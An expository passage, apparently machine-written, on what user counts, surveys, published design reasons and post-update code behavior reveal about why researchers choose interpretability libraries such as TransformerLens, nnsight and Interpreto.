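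Even a perfect count of users would show little about why they chose a library. In the worked example, every user after the fifth chooses A, although half of them like B better, so only the first five choices reveal a preference. A library's early users are therefore more informative than its later ones, and people who choose a less popular library are more informative still. If A leads by 50 users and each user adds 0.1 points to a library's value, someone who picks B must think it at least 5 points better than A for other reasons. A few hundred researchers who chose nnsight while most of their colleagues used TransformerLens could tell us more about the merits of the two than thousands who followed the majority.

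Surveys could ask users directly why they chose a library. Larson announced a permanent survey of TransformerLens users, mainly to collect feedback on the software. It could also ask whether they knew that the old version changed a model's weights, and which library they would choose if all their colleagues used another. However, people who have stopped using TransformerLens are unlikely to answer, and respondents may invent reasons for a choice they never thought about.

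Poché and colleagues give brief reasons for several of Interpreto's defaults. For example, the library works with logits because converting them to probabilities makes each class's score depend on all the others. It reports importance by word because pieces of words can be hard to interpret. Because these reasons are published, anyone can assess them, but they are the developers' reasons, and users may not have read them.

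Users' behavior after a default changes is harder to fake. Users of the new TransformerLens who want the old weight processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Direct logit attribution may need it, but activation patching measured by logit difference doesn't. If users understand this, the call should appear much more often in public code for the first method than for the second. If they copy examples, its use should depend mainly on whether they started from the README or the migration guide.

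For now, anyone can avoid the question by staying with `HookedTransformer`, but its remaining users will have to choose once the maintainers remove it.
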